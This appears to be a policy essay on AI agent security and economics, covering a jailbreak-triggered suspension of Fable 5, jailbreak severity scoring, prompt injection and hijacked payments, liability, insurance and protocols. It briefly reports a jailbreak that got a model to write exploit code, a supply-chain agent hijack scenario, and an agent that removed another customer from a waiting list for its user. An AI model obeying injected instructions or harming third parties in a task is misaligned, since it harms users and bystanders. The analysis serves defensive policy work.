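A reported jailbreak was at least part of the reason for the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could write the same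 code, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic benefits from that finding, but if it is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. The company objected that if the government recalled everyone's models over narrow jailbreaks, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic does want governments to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

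The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Customers therefore lost their agents for nearly three weeks because of what other people had done with the model. The order was meant to stop jailbreaks, but it may have left companies that switched to Opus 4.8, which was still available, more exposed to prompt injection. In Anthropic's coding tests without added safeguards, attempts to hijack Opus 4.8 succeeded about 16 times as often as attempts on Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. The new classifier also increases this exposure, though to a lesser degree, because it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

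Companies can prepare for such orders by testing a second model, including its resistance to injections. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Both precautions make agents more expensive to use.

### Rating how serious an attack is

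Every model can be jailbroken somehow, so governments need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. Anthropic has published a draft of a scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a jailbreak on the same four qualities that make one "critical", including how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one before.

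The score depends on what attackers can already do. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak scores zero. The jailbreak that Amazon reported would presumably score very low too.

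This scale isn't useful for prompt injection, and Anthropic doesn't offer it for that. A hidden request to forward someone's tax documents gives the attacker no hacking ability, so it would score zero on the first question and the scoring would stop there. Buyers of agents need a scale that rates what the hijacked agent can reach, how many users the attack works on, whether the user has to do anything for it to succeed, and whether anyone can reverse the damage.

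### Official advice to companies

On 1 May, the American agency CISA (2026) announced joint advice from six security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them unrestricted access. It also recommends putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security methods and standards mature. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted.

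This advice is the clearest official backing for keeping agents out of high-stakes work. But the agencies can't enforce it, and they acknowledge that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence. The advice may matter more after something goes wrong, when a court or an insurer asks whether a company took reasonable care.

Some of the detailed recommendations are more useful than the general warning. In one of the document's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request and forbidding agents from changing their own. They also want the people who design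 or run the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

A task that looks low-risk may not be. Using an agent to sort bug reports, for example, apparently gave an attacker the credentials for publishing Cline. A better guide to the risk is David C's rule of assuming that an attacker will do the worst the agent's tools allow.

### Who pays for a hijacked payment

If a web page hijacks a consumer's shopping agent and the agent sends $400 to a thief, the consumer could end up paying. Under US rules for debit cards and bank transfers, the bank bears most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer. However, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it access to the account. That exception makes sense for a relative who borrows a card, but it is unclear how it applies to software that the consumer connected to the account.

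Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000. This rule, too, assumes that the fraudster tricked the customer, but a prompt injection may trick only the agent.

Businesses have less protection. In the United States, a business normally bears the loss from a fraudulent payment if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. A hijacked agent uses the business's real credentials, so its payments will usually pass that procedure. The business could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but software contracts commonly limit what the vendor has to pay.

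In Anderson's history of cash machines, banks that could blame their customers for fraud grew careless, which suggests that these rules will affect the amount of fraud. With agents, the developer has the most control over *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the company that deploys the agent has the most control over *L*, the loss. Splitting the loss gives developers a reason to train resistant models and companies a reason to restrict their agents' access. Either would have less reason to do so if the other paid for everything.

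Liability could also stop companies from using agents at their customers' expense. In the earlier example, losing the customer database costs $200 million, but the company bears only $50,000 of that. Using the agent is profitable as long as the company's share stays below $100,000, or 0.05% of the total loss. A law that made the company pay even 1% of customers' losses would make it unprofitable to use an agent with access to the database. Most companies would probably remove that access and keep the agent. Such a law would do less to deter a company that can't pay the damages, unless the company also has to carry insurance.

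### Insurance

Insurance lets a company use an agent when the average loss from attacks is acceptable but the worst loss is not. Suppose the agent in the supplier example handles 10,000 emails a year and saves $20,000. One email in 50,000 carries a successful attack, and each attack costs $50,000, so the average loss is $10,000 a year. An insurer that adds 30% for its costs would charge $13,000, leaving the company $7,000 better off without the risk of a ruinous year. If the company capped payments so that an attack could cost at most $5,000, the premium would fall to $1,300, which gives the company an incentive of $11,700 a year to use the safer design.

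Insurers are currently moving away from covering AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusions define generative AI broadly, as any trained system that can create content or responses, including code. They apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injury and property damage and so usually wouldn't cover a stolen payment anyway.

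Changes to cyber policies matter more. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are narrowing AI cover separately in several kinds of policy, sometimes through small changes in definitions, so a company may find that none of its policies covers a particular loss. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, thinks existing policies may still cover many AI losses, such as privacy claims and business interruption. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a specialist who expects insurers to adopt AI exclusions rapidly in most kinds of policy, but says nobody will know how widely they apply until customers renew.

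One good reason for insurers' caution is that so many companies use the same few models. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the one above and the attacks are unrelated, it can expect to face about 200 claims a year, costing $10 million, and collect $13 million in premiums. If one attack works on all 1,000 in the same week, the claims come to $50 million. The insurer could limit its total payout for any single attack, or make sure its customers don't all use one model, but either step would make the cover less generous or harder to sell.

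Adversa AI, which sells AI security testing, expects insurers to ask for proof of controls such as tests of prompt injection defences, full logs and quick ways to revoke an agent's credentials. It predicts that companies without such controls will face exclusions or bear more of each loss themselves. Requiring these controls would help if they reduced losses, but insurers usually learn what reduces losses from past claims, and so far few losses are known.

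### Bounties, alerts and protocols

Bug bounties pay people to report attacks instead of using or selling them. Anthropic now runs one through HackerOne, which manages such programmes, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. A bounty works best when it pays more than the finder could earn from the attack, but that will be difficult once agents control large payments. It also helps only if the developer can fix the flaws people report, which isn't guaranteed, as the repeated repairs to Perplexity's Comet browser show.

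Shared alerts could protect companies that an attack hasn't yet reached. They could also help stop a worm, because owners who know what to look for can clean up faster. The Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to send a first warning about a flaw that attackers are exploiting, but the warning goes to the authorities, who still have to pass it on. An attack that reaches 1,000 agents an hour would reach 24,000 by the deadline. AI companies could alert each other directly much faster, but a false alarm might make thousands of agents reject harmless documents at once.

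Protocols could build in some protection for everyone. The Model Context Protocol allows tools to be labeled read-only or destructive, but under its specification, developers should not trust these labels unless they trust the tool's source. The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse each tool call, but states that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles. The six agencies want tool descriptions written in a plain, standard format because, they say, agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

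A more ambitious protocol would carry FIDES's labels, so that text from a stranger stayed marked as untrusted when one company's agent passed it to another's. In the earlier example, the part of the research agent's report that came from a website would reach the payments agent marked as untrusted. But a dishonest or hijacked sender could label its own text as trusted, so the receiving company would still have to decide whose labels to believe. Many companies would also have to adopt the protocol before it helped much.

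### Whether intervention speeds or slows adoption

Rules slow adoption most when their cost doesn't depend on how much a company uses its agent. If an agent saves $2 per email and handles 10,000 emails a year, a $100,000 annual audit adds $10 per email, so the company loses money by using the agent. At 10 million emails a year, the audit adds only one cent per email. Expensive requirements could therefore keep small companies from using agents while hardly affecting large ones.

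Rules can also keep weak methods in use. The six agencies reasonably recommend prompt injection filters as one of several layers. If a regulator or insurer required them, companies might have to keep filters that block a lot of legitimate work, even with models that hardly needed them. A rule about results stays useful longer. For example, "No agent may pay a new account without approval from a person" makes sense whichever model the agent uses, and an inspector can check it without measuring how often attacks succeed.

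Limiting customers' losses can make a risky technology easier to adopt. Since the 1970s, US law has capped cardholders' losses from unauthorised credit card use at $50, which probably helped people trust cards even though fraud never stopped. A similar cap for shopping agents would let people try them without risking their savings. Banks and developers would bear the remaining losses, so they would have good reason to limit what an agent can spend.
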